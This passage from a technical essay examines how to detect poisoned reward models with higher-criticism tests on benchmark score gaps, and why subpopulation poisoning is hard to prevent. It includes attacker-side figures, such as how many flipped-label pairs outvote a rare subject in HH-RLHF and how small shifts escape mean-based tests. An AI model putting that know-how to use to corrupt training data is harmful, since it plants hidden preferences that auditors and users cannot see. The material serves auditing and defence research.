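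Donoho and Jin study when a test can tell these two situations apart. The obvious test averages all n numbers. The average shifts by ε × μ and has a standard error of 1/√n, so the shift amounts to

√n × ε × μ

standard errors. If ε is much smaller than 1/√n, this is close to zero unless μ is enormous, so a test of the mean fails. The limit 1/√n is 2.3% of items for RewardBench 2, 1.8% for RewardBench and 0.8% for PPE. The 1/s² law for overall accuracy is the same result in another form, since accuracy is also an average over all items.

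Other tests can succeed below this limit because they look at the extremes. Tukey's idea, which he called higher criticism, was to count how many results are significant at some level and compare the count with what chance would produce. Donoho and Jin repeat the comparison at many levels and keep the largest discrepancy. Suppose the suspect's gaps on 24 of RewardBench's 2,985 items have shifted by three standard deviations. The average over all items moves by only 1.3 standard errors, which is not significant. But chance alone should put about three items beyond the 0.1% level, and here about 14 would be beyond it, an excess of 6.4 standard errors. (The threshold has to be higher than 1.96, because the test searches over many levels.)

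The detection boundary is the smallest shift that any test can find as n grows. Donoho and Jin write the affected share as ε = n^(−β) and the shift as μ = √(2r × ln n). For β between ½ and 1, detection is possible if

- r > β − ½, when β is at most ¾
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is above ¾

and below this boundary every method fails. They prove that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above it, without knowing the share or the shift in advance. A test of the single most extreme item, which is what Bonferroni amounts to, does equally well when β is at least ¾ but needs a larger shift when the affected items are less rare. The table compares the boundary with the shift that a one-sided test of the mean needs for 80% power.

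| Benchmark | Affected share | Affected items | Shift needed by a test of the mean | Shift at the detection boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.8% | 24 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| RewardBench | 0.1% | 3 | 46 | 2.5 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.1% | 16 | 20 | 2.0 |

The last column is too optimistic for benchmarks of this size, because the theory describes what happens as n grows without limit. Three items shifted by 2.5 standard deviations would be hard to notice among 2,985. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable than the individual numbers.

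The theory also assumes independent items and a known bell curve. Reward models satisfy neither exactly. For example, some runs are better or worse on many items at once. The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) describes extensions for cases where the affected items vary more than the others, or where the curve is unknown but symmetric. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) reports that higher criticism reaches the boundary in many other settings, but that its use with several measurements per item is less clear. Nobody seems to have applied higher criticism to a poisoned reward model.

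Higher criticism can't be applied to a list of right and wrong rankings. An item looks the same whether the corruption or the random seed turned it from right to wrong, so there are no extreme values to count. When the test is applied to score gaps, it may show only that some items have shifted, because identifying which ones takes a larger shift. An auditor could have good evidence that the two models differ on a few items without knowing what those items are about. Leaving an honest data source out of the clean runs could produce the same pattern.

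### When poisoned labels outvote honest ones

All of these tests examine a finished model. Preventing the corruption during training may not be possible, since Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no training method can resist a poisoning attack on a subpopulation.

Suppose the data fall into k separate groups, each example has one of two labels, and the learner is given each example's group. The learner is locally dependent: it chooses a label for each group using only the labels in that group, and it picks the majority. The attacker finds the smallest group in the dataset and adds a copy of each of its examples with the label reversed. The learner can't distinguish the honest labels from the reversed ones, so it keeps its original decision with a probability of at most one half. Adding one more poisoned example gives the other label a majority.

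The smallest of k groups can't contain more than 1/k of the n examples, so the attacker needs at most about n/k poisoned ones. If the smallest group's share of the population is known, the attacker almost always needs less than twice that share of the dataset. Jagielski and colleagues consider a dataset with 1,000 examples and five groups, the smallest with a share of 1%. The first bound is 200 poisoned examples, but 20 are almost always enough. By the same logic, a subject that takes up 0.1% of the 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF has about 160 honest pairs, and 161 poisoned ones would outnumber them.

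Reward models don't fit the theorem's assumptions exactly. They aren't locally dependent, as the spread of a preference from one drug company to another shows, so honest pairs on related subjects may partly correct a poisoned one. Jagielski and colleagues also report a gap between the theorem and their experiments. Even when they added two poisoned examples for every honest one in a group, accuracy on that group never fell to zero, and some groups were hard to attack.

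Their tests of existing defences gave equally mixed results. One defence, TRIM, repeatedly retrains a model without the examples it fits worst. On photographs of faces, TRIM cut the damage to one group from 48 points to nothing, but raised the damage to another from 24 points to 26. A second defence, activation clustering, found all the poisoned examples in one attack. But it removed a quarter of the training set in the process, and the damage to the target group fell only from 22 points to 19.

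The theorem covers defences that use only the training data. It doesn't apply to an auditor who has separate items with trustworthy labels, because those labels show which side of the vote was honest. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set as a possible way round their result, although building one requires knowing which groups an attacker might choose. The labels must also come from a source the attacker couldn't reach. If an auditor tests on held-out items from a poisoned dataset, the corrupted model will agree with the poisoned labels, and its accuracy on the target slice may go up.
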